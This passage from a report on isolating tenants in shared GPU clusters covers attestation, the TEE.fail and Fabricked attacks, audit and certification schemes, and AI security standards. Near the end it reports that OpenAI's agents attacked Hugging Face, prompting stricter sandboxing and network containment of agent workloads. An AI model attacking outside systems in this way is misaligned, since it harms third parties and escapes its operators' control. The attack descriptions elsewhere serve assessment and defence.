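Outsiders can't yet check the proof. AWS has released its general proof tools as a library called AutoCorrode and has published a white paper on the engine's scope and assumptions. Saidi says that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) has a slide that lists the white paper under the heading "Independent Validation of Our Claims", but the paper isn't independent, because AWS published it about its own product. The slide also lists a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, but AWS hadn't announced the engine by then.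 By contrast, anyone can download seL4's code and proofs and run the checker.

AWS still deserves credit for proving properties of code that customers use, and for designing the engine so that the rest of the hypervisor doesn't need the same level of trust. It's fair to say that AWS has verified specified operations of the engine that controls access to VMs on Graviton5 servers, assuming that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, but "formally verified hypervisor" is too broad a description of that result.

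### Why timing falls outside these proofs

In the seL4 model, time advances one timer tick at a time. A program on a real processor can measure differences of a few nanoseconds and use them to tell whether another program has displaced its data from a cache. The model contains no such caches or delays, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Buckley and colleagues worked on closing this gap with a design called time protection. When the processor switches tenants, the kernel resets the caches and predictors inside the core, then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the duration of the reset could reveal what the previous tenant did. The kernel also gives each tenant separate areas of the larger caches outside the core.

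Time protection requires hardware support. Buckley and colleagues note that mainstream x86 and Arm processors contain state that no documented instruction can reset. They used an experimental RISC-V processor with a new instruction that resets everything in the core. They proved that time protection works if the kernel and the hardware meet certain requirements, but had not connected this result to the main seL4 proofs. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) describes work on part of that connection, which was still in progress in November 2025.

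Even a finished proof would cover only a single processor core and would exclude the memory controller, through which Song and colleagues measured a leak between separate GPUs. AWS deals with timing by limiting which critical resources customers share, a conservative design described in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. This is sensible, but an assessor should treat it as a configuration to check rather than as part of the proof.

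Accelerators add more unmodelled state. An NVIDIA GPU has its own small processors, which run firmware and help manage memory and schedule work. Neither the seL4 proof nor the Nitro proof models them. A hypervisor proof could establish that only tenant A's VM controls a particular GPU, but if two tenants share a GPU, their separation depends on circuits and firmware that the proof doesn't describe. To extend time protection to a GPU, its designers would also need a way to reset or divide components such as the GH200's migration counters, which all its partitions share.

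### GPU attestation step by step

A correct isolation program protects tenants only if the server is running it. Attestation lets a tenant check this remotely, using a key that the operator shouldn't be able to copy. It works roughly as follows on NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, which began with the H100.

1. **Device key.** During manufacture, each GPU gets a unique private key, which stays in the chip. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key.
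2. **Measurements.** As the GPU starts, it calculates hashes of its firmware and records security settings. If anyone changes the firmware, the hash changes too.
3. **Fresh challenge.** The verifier, which may be the tenant or a service that the tenant trusts, sends a new random number.
4. **Signed report.** The GPU signs the random number together with the measurements. Its signing key traces back to the device key through certificates.
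5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them, and looks for its own random number. It then compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release.
6. **Key release.** If everything matches, a key server sends the key that decrypts the tenant's model or data.

Without the random number, an operator could save a good report, load different firmware, and send the old report whenever anyone asked. The check protects the model only if the tenant withholds the key until the report passes. A tenant that uploads its model first and requests a report later can learn from a bad result only that the model was at risk. Wilson's rule for AWS's enclaves is also to verify the code before releasing anything sensitive.

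The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The tenant's program runs on an ordinary processor, inside a confidential VM that Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protects from the operator's hypervisor. The processor issues its own signed report about that VM. Software inside the VM then checks the GPU's report and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. The tenant needs this software to link the VM to the GPU, because the GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere answered the challenge.

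### Connecting a report to a proof

Attestation identifies a binary by its hash, but a proof usually concerns source code. To rely on both, a tenant needs evidence that the attested binary was built from the proved source. For seL4 on some processors, the automatic check of the binary provides that evidence. AWS's proof assumes that the Rust compiler is correct, so a customer would also need a trustworthy record of how AWS built the engine.

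An attestation report also has to cover the software that the proof is about. Wilson describes AWS's instance attestation, introduced in 2025, as a way to validate the software on a customer's own instance. The isolation engine runs beneath the instance, so a customer probably still has to trust AWS about which version a server has loaded. TDX and SEV-SNP try to protect the VM even from a malicious hypervisor, so their reports don't need to identify the hypervisor.

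### What confidential computing encrypts

"Encrypted in use" can suggest that a GPU calculates on encrypted numbers. In fact, it decrypts the data before calculating. The protection on current systems varies from one part of the machine to another:

| Where the data is | Protection | What the operator can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| The confidential VM's memory | The processor encrypts it | Which areas of memory the VM uses, and when |
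| The link between processor and GPU | The VM and the GPU encrypt and authenticate transfers | The size and timing of transfers |
| The H100's own memory | No encryption, but the chip blocks access from the host | How long the GPU is busy, and roughly how much power it uses |
| NVLink between GPUs | No encryption on the H100; the newer Blackwell generation can encrypt it | The volume and timing of traffic, where the operator can measure them |
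| The fabric between servers | None from the GPU's confidential mode; the tenant has to add its own | Addresses, volume and timing, and the content if the tenant adds no encryption |

The H100 also turns off its performance counters in its normal confidential mode, because they could reveal what a tenant is doing. A separate developer mode leaves them on, so the verifier should check the mode as well as the firmware version.

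These protections do little against a neighbour who measures timing. Encrypted writes keep a memory controller as busy as ordinary ones, so a delay like the one Song and colleagues measured could still occur. Confidential mode may lengthen the delay, because the H100 passes encrypted data through a temporary area in host memory. Anyone relying on confidential mode to stop such a leak would need to repeat the measurement with the mode on.

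Encryption at the VM's edge also does not separate tenants who share a model server inside the VM, because the server has to decrypt every tenant's prompt before the model can process it.

### Claims that attestation supports

AWS defines attestation as a way to prove cryptographically that only trusted software is running. "Trusted" here means the software matches an approved list. It might still have a flaw, or the operator might have configured it badly.

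| Claim | Does attestation support it? |
|---|---|
| This is a genuine GPU of the stated model | Yes, if its key is still secret |
| The GPU loaded a firmware version that fixes a known flaw | Yes, if the report measures that firmware |
| Confidential mode is on and the developer mode is off | Yes |
| The previous tenant left no altered firmware | Only for the components that the report measures |
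| The fabric's partition keys are correct | No; they are settings on other devices |
| The model server keeps each tenant's cache separate | No; at most, it identifies the server's code and settings |
| No timing channel exists | No; a device with approved firmware can still leak |

For the claims it supports, attestation is better evidence than the version checks described earlier, which rely on whatever the machine's software reports. It can also help with reused DPUs, which reinstalling the server doesn't clean. If a DPU can sign a report of its firmware and operating system, the provider can compare that report with reference values at every handover. The provider would still have to check the firewall rules separately, because a DPU whose firmware matches the reference values can still enforce the wrong rules.

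An attestation report describes the software as it was when measured. If an attacker exploits a flaw in approved software an hour later, the next report may look the same, because the measured files haven't changed.

### TEE.fail and the value of one stolen key

The procedure depends on the signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack that extracts a signing key. *Poster*, a short summary of the work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls the attack TEE.fail, where TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general name for protected areas such as confidential VMs. An attacker with physical access puts a device between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such a setup was about $170,000.

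The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used such patterns to recover an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a false report for any computer, including one with no protection. They also recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on AMD's newest server processors.

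According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can use the extracted keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. The researchers forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without taking a key from a GPU. The applications they tested accepted both reports and ran their AI workloads without protection. The GPU's cryptography worked as designed, but the forged processor report removed the link between the GPU and the tenant's VM.

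The result matters even to tenants whose own servers haven't been tampered with. As a made-up example, suppose a verifier accepts reports from any of 10,000 machines, and each machine has an independent 0.01% chance that its key has been stolen. The chance that at least one key has been stolen is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the verifier accepts only the eight machines that the tenant rents, the chance falls to 0.08%. Chuang and colleagues recommend such allowlists for machines in physically secure places, and say that several services are adopting them or adding checks of a machine's location.

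Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel assigned no CVE number and AMD planned no firmware update. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. The vendors' documentation likewise leaves physical security to the data centre. A customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator therefore still has to trust anyone with physical access to the server.

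### Fabricked and attacks by the host

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware explains that it exploits how AMD's processors set up memory routing at startup. A malicious cloud host can interfere with this routing and stop SEV-SNP from setting up its protection properly. The host can then read and change a confidential VM's memory, and forge the attestation report that the tenant would use to detect the problem. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time.

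SEV-SNP is meant to stop a hostile host, so AMD could not consistently dismiss this attack as it had dismissed TEE.fail. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack on the same internal network and reports that AMD accepted it as in scope, published an advisory and assigned two CVE numbers. After any such advisory, a verifier should raise the minimum firmware version it accepts and check whether the flaw could also have let someone forge the version number in the report.

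Settings can matter as much as versions. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found that SEV-SNP can't guarantee integrity when simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once, is on. SEV-SNP's report includes whether this feature is enabled, so a tenant can refuse to release its key to a server that has it on. That check is useful only while the report is trustworthy.

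### Which attacks a co-tenant could use

A tenant can't carry out TEE.fail or Fabricked from inside a rented VM. TEE.fail requires access to the server's memory sockets, and Fabricked requires control of the host's software as it starts. Both attacks therefore matter mainly to a tenant worried about the operator, one of its employees, or an intruder who has already taken over the operator's systems. A bank concerned mainly about attacks by other customers should focus first on the hypervisor, the network settings and the shared GPU.

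A co-tenant could become this kind of attacker in two ways. First, she could escape from her VM and take over the host, much as the container attacks described earlier crossed a weaker boundary. Confidential computing should then provide another layer of protection, but an attack like Fabricked could remove it if she also gained control of how the server starts. Second, where customers rent whole servers one after another, a provider might let a customer change the server's start-up firmware and not restore it afterwards. That customer could then prepare the machine for an attack on the next customer. Neither case appears in the published demonstrations, but a provider that rents out bare-metal servers should test whether its customers can make such changes.

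## What existing audits and certificates test

Few customers can test a provider's cluster by attacking it, and few can read the results when someone else does. Most rely on certificates. How well a certificate supports a claim of isolation depends on its published requirements and on which parts of the cluster the assessor examined.

### From scope to renewal

To get a certificate, a GPU rental provider first sets the scope, which is the services, sites and systems that the assessment will cover. The certification scheme lists the controls, or requirements, that the provider has to meet. The provider gathers evidence for each control, such as policies, settings, logs and earlier test reports. An assessor interviews staff, examines the evidence (usually a sample of it) and writes a report. If the report is good enough, the provider gets its certificate, and it has to repeat some or all of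 the work to keep it.

In most schemes, the provider chooses and pays the assessor. Assessors have licences and reputations to lose, so their reports have some value, but an assessor who wants two more weeks to attack the GPU fabric has to ask the provider to pay for the extra time.

Evidence for the same control can also vary in depth. For a firewall rule that should keep tenant A out of tenant B's network, an assessor can read the policy that calls for the rule, look up the rule on the device, or measure whether the device blocks the traffic. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services that federal agencies use, now requires more than the policy in part of its scheme. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) directs assessors to check both the setting and its effect, and not to rely on documents or screenshots. Measuring blocked traffic is still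 easier than trying to bypass the firewall from inside tenant A, which only some schemes require.

### How a valid certificate can miss the accelerators

A startup that sells access to a language model might rent GPU servers from a neocloud, which rents floor space in a data centre. In this example, the startup's audit report covers its web application and lists the neocloud as a supplier. The neocloud's certificate covers its customer portal and support staff, and the data centre's covers locks, power and cooling. A customer who asks the startup about security may receive three genuine documents, even though no assessor has examined the GPU servers or the fabric.

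Accountants who write SOC 2 reports, a common type of security report, can leave a supplier's controls out of the assessment and list the controls that the provider assumes the supplier has. They call this the carve-out method. They can instead include the supplier's controls, but the supplier then has to open its systems to the accountants.

Leaving out a supplier is often sensible. FedRAMP's penetration test guidance (2022) lets a provider that builds on an authorised service skip attacks already addressed in that service's assessment, though the provider must justify each control it inherits this way. Without this exemption, every company on a large cloud would have to commission its own attack on the same hypervisor.

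The arrangement can fail when the upper provider divides a resource that the lower provider did not. For example, a cloud may assign whole GPUs to each customer and pass its tests on that basis. If a customer time-slices its GPUs among its own users, the cloud's assessor has not tested the boundary between those users. The customer's own assessor should test it, but can do so only if told that it exists.

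FedRAMP's newer rules make inherited parts easier to spot. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to document how and why it uses each relevant outside resource, and what limits the possible harm to federal customers' data. According to FedRAMP's website changelog (2026), public product pages have listed these resources since 2 November 2026, separating those with a FedRAMP certification from those without. A customer may be able to learn from such a page whose machines a service runs on, but she still has to ask whether anyone has tested the boundary between those machines' tenants by attacking it.

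### FedRAMP's two attacks from a tenant's position

The 2022 guidance required testing for six kinds of attack, two of which begin from a customer's account. A provider could mark a kind as out of scope if it didn't apply, such as attacks through a mobile app when the provider had no app.

In the tenant-to-management attack, the tester gets the highest permissions a customer can have and tries to reach systems that only the provider's staff should control. If the provider rents out infrastructure, the tester starts from a hosted network, server or platform. Any agent or interface that connects the tenant's space to the layers below is in scope. On a GPU cluster, that could reasonably include the scheduler, the DPU and the servers' management controllers.

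For the tenant-to-tenant attack, the provider supplies two full customer tenants in its production environment, and the tester tries to use one to compromise the other. The test has to cover authentication, data access, user permissions and sessions.

This is close to the two-account test described earlier, and several of its details are well chosen. The tester may not rely on automated scans alone and must explain how several weaknesses could combine into one attack route, as in the worst SemiAnalysis case. If the provider refuses to allow an attack, the assessor can record the refusal as a high-risk finding. The first test must be no more than six months old when the assessor submits her report. The provider must then retest at least every 12 months unless the authorising body agrees otherwise.

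The guidance is less consistent about where to test. One passage rules out development environments because they rarely match the production system. A later passage accepts a mix of production and development instances for the second tenant, if the assessor confirms that the attacks still work. A development cluster may have a different fabric or none, so a customer should ask where the second tenant ran.

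A larger limitation is that FedRAMP describes both attacks as a "full application test". *A Breakdown of FedRAMP Penetration Test Guidance 3.0* (2022), by Schellman, a firm that performs these assessments, labels both "Web Application". The tester logs in as an application user and tries to obtain higher privileges or another tenant's data. This suits a payroll website, and on a GPU cluster it might reveal a monitoring key that can read every tenant's records. But a tester who works only through the application won't query the InfiniBand directory, search a reused disk or time another tenant's memory accesses.

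The guidance doesn't forbid those tests, and assessors are expected to choose tactics that fit the system. But it doesn't mention accelerators, side channels or residual data, so two competent assessors could follow it and examine quite different parts of the same cluster.

### What the 2026 rules changed

On 24 June 2026, FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which Schellman (2026) calls the programme's biggest overhaul in years. There are now two routes to certification. The older, Rev5, uses controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security requirements from the US standards institute NIST. The newer, 20x, relies more on measurable evidence that a provider can produce automatically. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer a pilot.

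The effect on tenant separation is clearest in CA-8, the Rev5 control for penetration testing. FedRAMP's earlier version, preserved in Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing (L)(M)(H)*, required a test at least once a year and referred to the penetration-test guidance. In FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, the provider fills in the frequency and the systems to be tested. The control no longer refers to that guidance, and it doesn't mention the tenant-to-tenant attack. It now treats penetration testing as part of vulnerability detection.

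FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets rules for how providers find and respond to weaknesses. It becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers must search for weaknesses persistently, using "appropriate techniques" such as penetration testing, scanning, bug bounties and automated tests. Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* concludes that providers now set the scope of a penetration test based on their own boundary and risks, with no fixed list of attacks. Elevate is a consultancy that prepares providers for assessment and sells this kind of work, but its reading matches the rules. It adds that an independent team must still carry out the test.

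FedRAMP removed most of its fixed values because it had found that providers tend to treat a minimum as a maximum. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that if a rule requires something every 30 days, providers aim for 30 days even when their commercial service does it daily. This argument is good for scanning, which a careful provider does continually anyway, but weaker for test attacks between tenants, which are expensive and can embarrass whoever commissions them. A provider that leaves a published container flaw unfixed for a year, as some in the SemiAnalysis tests did, seems unlikely to order a tenant-to-tenant attack that nobody requires.

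The 2022 guidance had the provider bypass web firewalls and other blocking devices for tests from the internet, so that the tester examined the system behind them. The new rules instead advise providers not to weaken their security to make assessment easier. This is safer for customers, but when an attack fails, the tester may not know whether the tenant boundary or an outer filter stopped it.

In some respects the new rules are stricter. In May 2026, FedRAMP replaced its old impact levels with classes A to D. A Class C provider should at least partly mitigate the most damaging of its likely exploitable weaknesses within two days of evaluating them, or four days if they can't be reached from the internet. Providers should also automatically check samples of any systems they add or significantly change. A provider that met these targets would almost certainly not have left a serious container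 flaw open for a year.

Services will move to the new rules at different times. Those with an existing Rev5 certification generally have to adopt them at the first independent assessment completed after 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, but it expects existing Rev5 certifications to remain active until at least 31 December 2028. Two services with a FedRAMP certification may therefore have had quite different tests. A customer can ask each one for the date of its last tenant-to-tenant attack test and a list of what the tester could reach.

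### Separation under FedRAMP 20x

A FedRAMP 20x provider in Class C needs a yearly independent assessment covering all the scheme's Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service does. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes one indicator on using logical networking to control the flow of traffic and another on limiting how far an intruder could move after compromising one machine. A third, optional in some cases, concerns unwanted elements left behind after changes.

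These indicators overlap with much of what a good isolation test examines, but they don't mention tenants or accelerators. An assessor could take "traffic flow controls" to include the partitions of an InfiniBand fabric, or she could check only the firewall. She may also test only a sample of servers, which can easily miss one whose port is still in a previous tenant's partition.

The indicators refer to more detailed NIST controls, including SC-4, which requires a system to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. NIST explains that SC-4 applies to data an earlier user leaves in a resource and doesn't cover covert channels. A separate control, SC-31, calls for an analysis of possible covert channels and an estimate of their maximum bandwidth, much as the Orange Book did in 1985. But SC-31 isn't in NIST's baselines, the sets of controls NIST recommends for low-,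 moderate- and high-impact systems. A provider can therefore satisfy all three baselines without measuring a channel like the one Nazaraliyev and colleagues found between MIG partitions.

It's too early to judge how assessors will apply FedRAMP 20x to GPU clusters. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification only in November 2026.

### PCI DSS and the six-month test

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to companies that handle card data and to many of their suppliers, has the clearest rule on testing separation. Under Requirement A1.1.4 of version 4.0.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments*, a provider with several customers must penetration-test the separation between them at least every six months. This testing was only recommended practice until 31 March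 2025.

The accompanying advice suggests creating mock customer environments, then trying to enter one from another and from the internet. This avoids touching real customers' data, but a mock environment is useful only if it has the same hardware and settings as the real ones. The assessor reads the results of the latest test and verifies that they confirmed the separation.

Under Requirement 11.4.7, a provider with several customers must support their external penetration testing, either by showing them evidence of tests on the infrastructure they use or by giving them prompt access to run their own. The provider may choose to show evidence, so a customer can't count on getting access. External tests also start from outside the customer's environment, so they are a poor substitute for testing whether one tenant can attack another.

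A related rule, 11.4.6, covers the segmentation that separates card data from a provider's other networks. The PCI Security Standards Council says in *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) that providers must test this segmentation every six months and after any change to the method of segmentation. The tester can be an employee who is qualified and organisationally independent. Providers should also retest when a new attack such as GPUThor appears, even if nothing on the cluster has changed.

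The interval matters because a hole can open on any day between tests. Suppose tests take place every *T* months and each one finds an existing hole with probability *d*. A hole that opens on a random day then remains undiscovered for an average of

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-d}{d} \;=\; T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

months. The first term is the average wait for the next test, and the second allows for tests that miss the hole. With the 70% detection rate invented for the earlier example, the average is 5.6 months for six-monthly tests and 11.1 months for yearly ones. This assumes that every test has a fresh chance of success, which isn't true if the tester just repeats the same steps.

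The rule on tenant separation also has an exemption that is important for AI clusters. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1 apply?* explains that the appendix containing A1.1.4 does not apply when servers are dedicated to a single customer, or to companies that rent out only data-centre space, equipment and bandwidth. This is reasonable for a small web host, where a customer with a whole server shares little that matters, but tenants with dedicated GPU servers still share the fabric, which was at fault in both InfiniBand failures described earlier. The provider still has its other PCI duties, but it does not have to carry out the six-monthly test attack between customers.

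Many AI clusters hold no payment card data, so their operators can ignore PCI DSS. Its wording is still a useful model for a contract because it requires separation, requires an attempt to break that separation, and sets a deadline for the next attempt.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and C5

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a provider's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The provider describes its own system and chooses controls to meet the criteria.

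The criteria require restrictions on access to protected information, and their supporting notes mention network segmentation. The notes also list penetration testing as one way for managers to evaluate their controls, but it isn't required. Two providers can therefore both receive clean reports even if one was tested with a demanding attack between tenants and the other was assessed from a network diagram and a list of permissions. A customer needs the full report, which describes the auditor's tests, to tell the difference.

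One scheme may also accept another's result. According to Elevate's *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, a SOC 2 Type 2 report can serve as the prior audit that FedRAMP requires for Class A, a temporary certification lasting at most two years. A customer who sees both documents therefore can't assume that two teams have tested tenant isolation.

ISO/IEC 27001 certifies an organisation's system for managing security, including how it identifies risks, assigns responsibilities and selects controls. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller surveillance audits in between. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, including segregating networks and managing technical vulnerabilities. The provider's Statement of Applicability lists the controls it has adopted and its reasons for omitting others. A customer should read that document together with the certificate's scope, because a certificate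 for "cloud operations" at one office may not cover a GPU site in another country.

ISO/IEC 27017 adds guidance for cloud services, and its 2015 edition recommends that a provider protect each customer's virtual environment from other customers. Neither standard specifically requires testing that protection with an attack. "Virtual environment" also describes a VM much better than two prompts in one batch on a model server, so an auditor who follows the wording closely may never check the server's cache.

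Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes C5, a catalogue of criteria for cloud services. A C5 audit report resembles a SOC 2 report, but the criteria are more specific. The 2020 edition requires strict separation of customers' data on shared virtual and physical resources, and separation of their traffic on shared networks. It also requires a penetration test at least once a year, with a scope based on the provider's risk analysis. Unlike the PCI rule, C5 does not require this test to cover the separation between customers, so a provider could limit it to its public website. A customer should check which edition a report uses and whether the tester had a second tenant for testing that separation.

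### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 subject areas and builds on the association's older list of controls for cloud services. That list already included tenant separation and periodic penetration tests by independent third parties, as separate controls.

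The matrix also divides responsibility among the companies involved in an AI service, such as the cloud provider, the model provider and the business that builds the application. That could help in the case of the startup described earlier, because somebody has to claim responsibility for each control. But assigning a control doesn't test it, so the assessor still has to notice if the startup and the neocloud each believe the other isolates the KV cache.

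STAR for AI is the association's assurance programme based on the matrix. At Level 1, a provider publishes its answers to a questionnaire about itself. Level 2 adds outside certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The Level 1 answers have some value because customers and competitors can challenge them, but they are still the provider's own account. The Level 2 management certificate is weak evidence about the circuits of a GPU or the cache keys of a model server.

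### What Kubernetes AI Conformance checks

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the Kubernetes project, launched a conformance programme for AI platforms in November 2025. The programme is mainly meant to ensure that a workload built for one certified platform also runs on another. One requirement concerns isolation. Containers must access accelerators through Kubernetes' own resource management and the container runtime, which should prevent one workload from using or disturbing an accelerator assigned to another.

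The suggested test has two parts. First, the tester starts a container on a machine with accelerators, without requesting one, and checks that the container can't find any. Then the tester starts two containers with one accelerator each and checks that the first can't reach the second's accelerator. Vendors assess their own platforms and submit a checklist with links to public evidence. This process is more open than SOC 2, where customers often have to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report.

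Passing the test shows that a platform assigns devices to containers correctly. The test doesn't cover side channels or residual data, so a tenant whose container can't open a neighbour's GPU might still learn something from the timing of shared memory. If the operator time-slices a GPU, both containers legitimately hold the same device, so the second part of the test has no forbidden device to try. The test also doesn't check whether a tenant can escape from a container, so a host with the vulnerable version of NVIDIA's toolkit could pass and still let a tenant take over the machine.

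The vendor also tests its own installation, so the test won't reveal an operator's outdated software or wrong settings. The certificate still helps an operator choose a platform because it rules out one basic fault, but tenants need evidence from the cluster they will use.

### ClusterMAX as a private alternative

SemiAnalysis designed its ClusterMAX rating for buyers of GPU computing. It places clouds in tiers, with platinum at the top, based on security and other factors such as storage, networking, reliability, monitoring and price. SemiAnalysis decides what to test and can change its criteria as soon as a new attack appears, while an official scheme may need years to do so. SemiAnalysis's staff also know where GPU clusters tend to fail, and they have crossed real tenant boundaries, which few of the certificates above require anyone to attempt.

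The rating is a poor substitute for a certificate in other ways. A tier can't show how well a provider separates its tenants, because good prices or fast storage may have raised it. The criteria can change under the same name, as the requirement that mentioned vCluster did between June and September 2026. No outside body supervises the assessor, and the tests aren't repeated at fixed intervals. A buyer who wants to rely on the rating should ask the provider for the security findings behind it, the date of the tests and the type of cluster SemiAnalysis tested.

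### The schemes compared

In the last column, "depends on scope" means that the assessor may examine these layers, but a customer can't assume it from the certificate.

| Scheme | Who assesses | Interval | Does anyone have to attack tenant separation? | Accelerator, fabric and model server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Rev5 with the 2022 guidance | Usually a FedRAMP-recognised assessor | 12 months | Yes, from tenant to tenant and from tenant to management | Not named; depends on scope and inherited services |
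| FedRAMP 20x, Class C | A recognised assessor, or in rare cases FedRAMP | 12 months | No fixed tenant-to-tenant attack; the provider chooses its detection techniques | Not named in the separation indicators; depends on scope |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, A1.1.4 | A PCI assessor or the provider itself, using penetration-test results | Six months for the test | Yes, unless each customer has dedicated servers | Unknown; the requirement refers only to "customer environments" |
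| SOC 2 Type 2 | An independent accounting firm | Usually 12 months | No | Depends on scope |
| ISO/IEC 27001 with 27017 | A certification body | Three years, with surveillance audits | No | Depends on scope |
| C5, 2020 edition | An independent auditor | Usually 12 months | A yearly penetration test, but the risk analysis decides what it covers | Depends on scope |
| STAR for AI | The provider at Level 1; a certification body as well at Level 2 | Varies by level | Depends on how the provider meets the penetration-testing control | Depends on scope |
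| Kubernetes AI Conformance | The vendor, with public evidence | Tied to Kubernetes versions | Only a simple attempt to use another container's accelerator | Accelerator access only, under this requirement |
| ClusterMAX | SemiAnalysis | Irregular | Yes in its in-depth tests of 25 providers in 2026; unknown for each of the others it rated | Accelerator software and fabric; model servers only in part |

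## What a standard for model serving should require

Most certificates do not require an assessor to examine the accelerators or the model server. Several organisations have asked for more specific rules. OpenAI has done so both as a tenant in other companies' data centres and as an operator that has to contain its own AI agents.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six measures, including "network and tenant isolation guarantees" and audits designed for AI. An attacker who controls one tenant should not be able to reach model weights stored in another, and neither should the infrastructure provider's unauthorised staff. The post is mainly about protecting weights. It hardly discusses customers whose prompts share a model server, and it doesn't explain how to test the guarantees.

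OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set stricter rules for the company's research. The rules followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction" to it. Workloads that run model-written or other untrusted code now need a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also removed some shared services and designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service can't by itself give access to the internet or another internal network.

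An assessor could test that last rule by giving a tester full control of one workload, then of one supporting service, and checking whether she can escape. But OpenAI wrote the rules for research workloads, and its post doesn't describe how it separates paying customers' prompts. The company reports "great cost and delays", and many workloads for its Astra model were still paused in August while staff moved them to the new environments.

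### What current standards and drafts say about sharing

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the US catalogue of security controls to AI. In October 2026, NIST replaced "Securing AI Systems" in the project's name to comply with an executive order on terminology. NIST had planned to publish the first drafts by June, but the newest text on the project page is still a January outline.

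NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is an outline that covers predictive AI, such as forecasting machine failures and screening job applicants. In both examples, another company may host the model, but the outline doesn't mention tenants, GPUs or accelerators. It proposes "System Partitioning", "Process Isolation" and penetration testing without giving details. It doesn't include SC-31, the existing control for analysing covert channels, though NIST describes its list of controls as incomplete.

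A separate NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is closer to the subject. It examines threats and gaps in the security of AI infrastructure. These include multi-tenant threats and accelerator vulnerability, according to the legal summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. An analysis of threats can guide a standard, but it doesn't give an auditor requirements to check.

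ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is already a formal standard in Europe, but it does not mention tenants, accelerators or caches. Under its closest provision, organisations' contracts with cloud operators should "support compliance with the above requirements". Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that another ETSI specification lists "AI accelerator resource isolation" as a core service. That phrase could mean hardware partitions or just a check that one container can't open another's GPU, so a buyer should ask which test a provider has passed.

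ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, gives guidance on threats to AI systems. According to ISO27001security's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard has about a page of advice on each threat. The commentary's examples include poisoned training data, model theft and prompt injection, but none concern shared accelerators or serving. The standard's annex on AI versions of conventional attacks might cover side channels.

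The research institute RAND introduced five security levels in 2024, based on how capable an attacker a laboratory can resist. At the top level, SL5, a system "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the most capable states, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* says that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends "on a CPU TEE rather than being accelerator-controlled", which falls short of SL5. The Task Force's *Open Questions* does not settle whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

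RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators could build SL5 sites for model serving today, using strict partitioning, one-way data links and formal methods. These sites would be purpose-built to protect models against states. A site could protect its weights very well and still let one customer detect another's prompts, so even an SL5 label would need a separate claim about isolation between tenants. RAND is also working on a standard for SL3, which NIST (2026) put on the agenda of a July workshop. That level may suit commercial clouds better, since RAND defined it around criminal groups and insiders.

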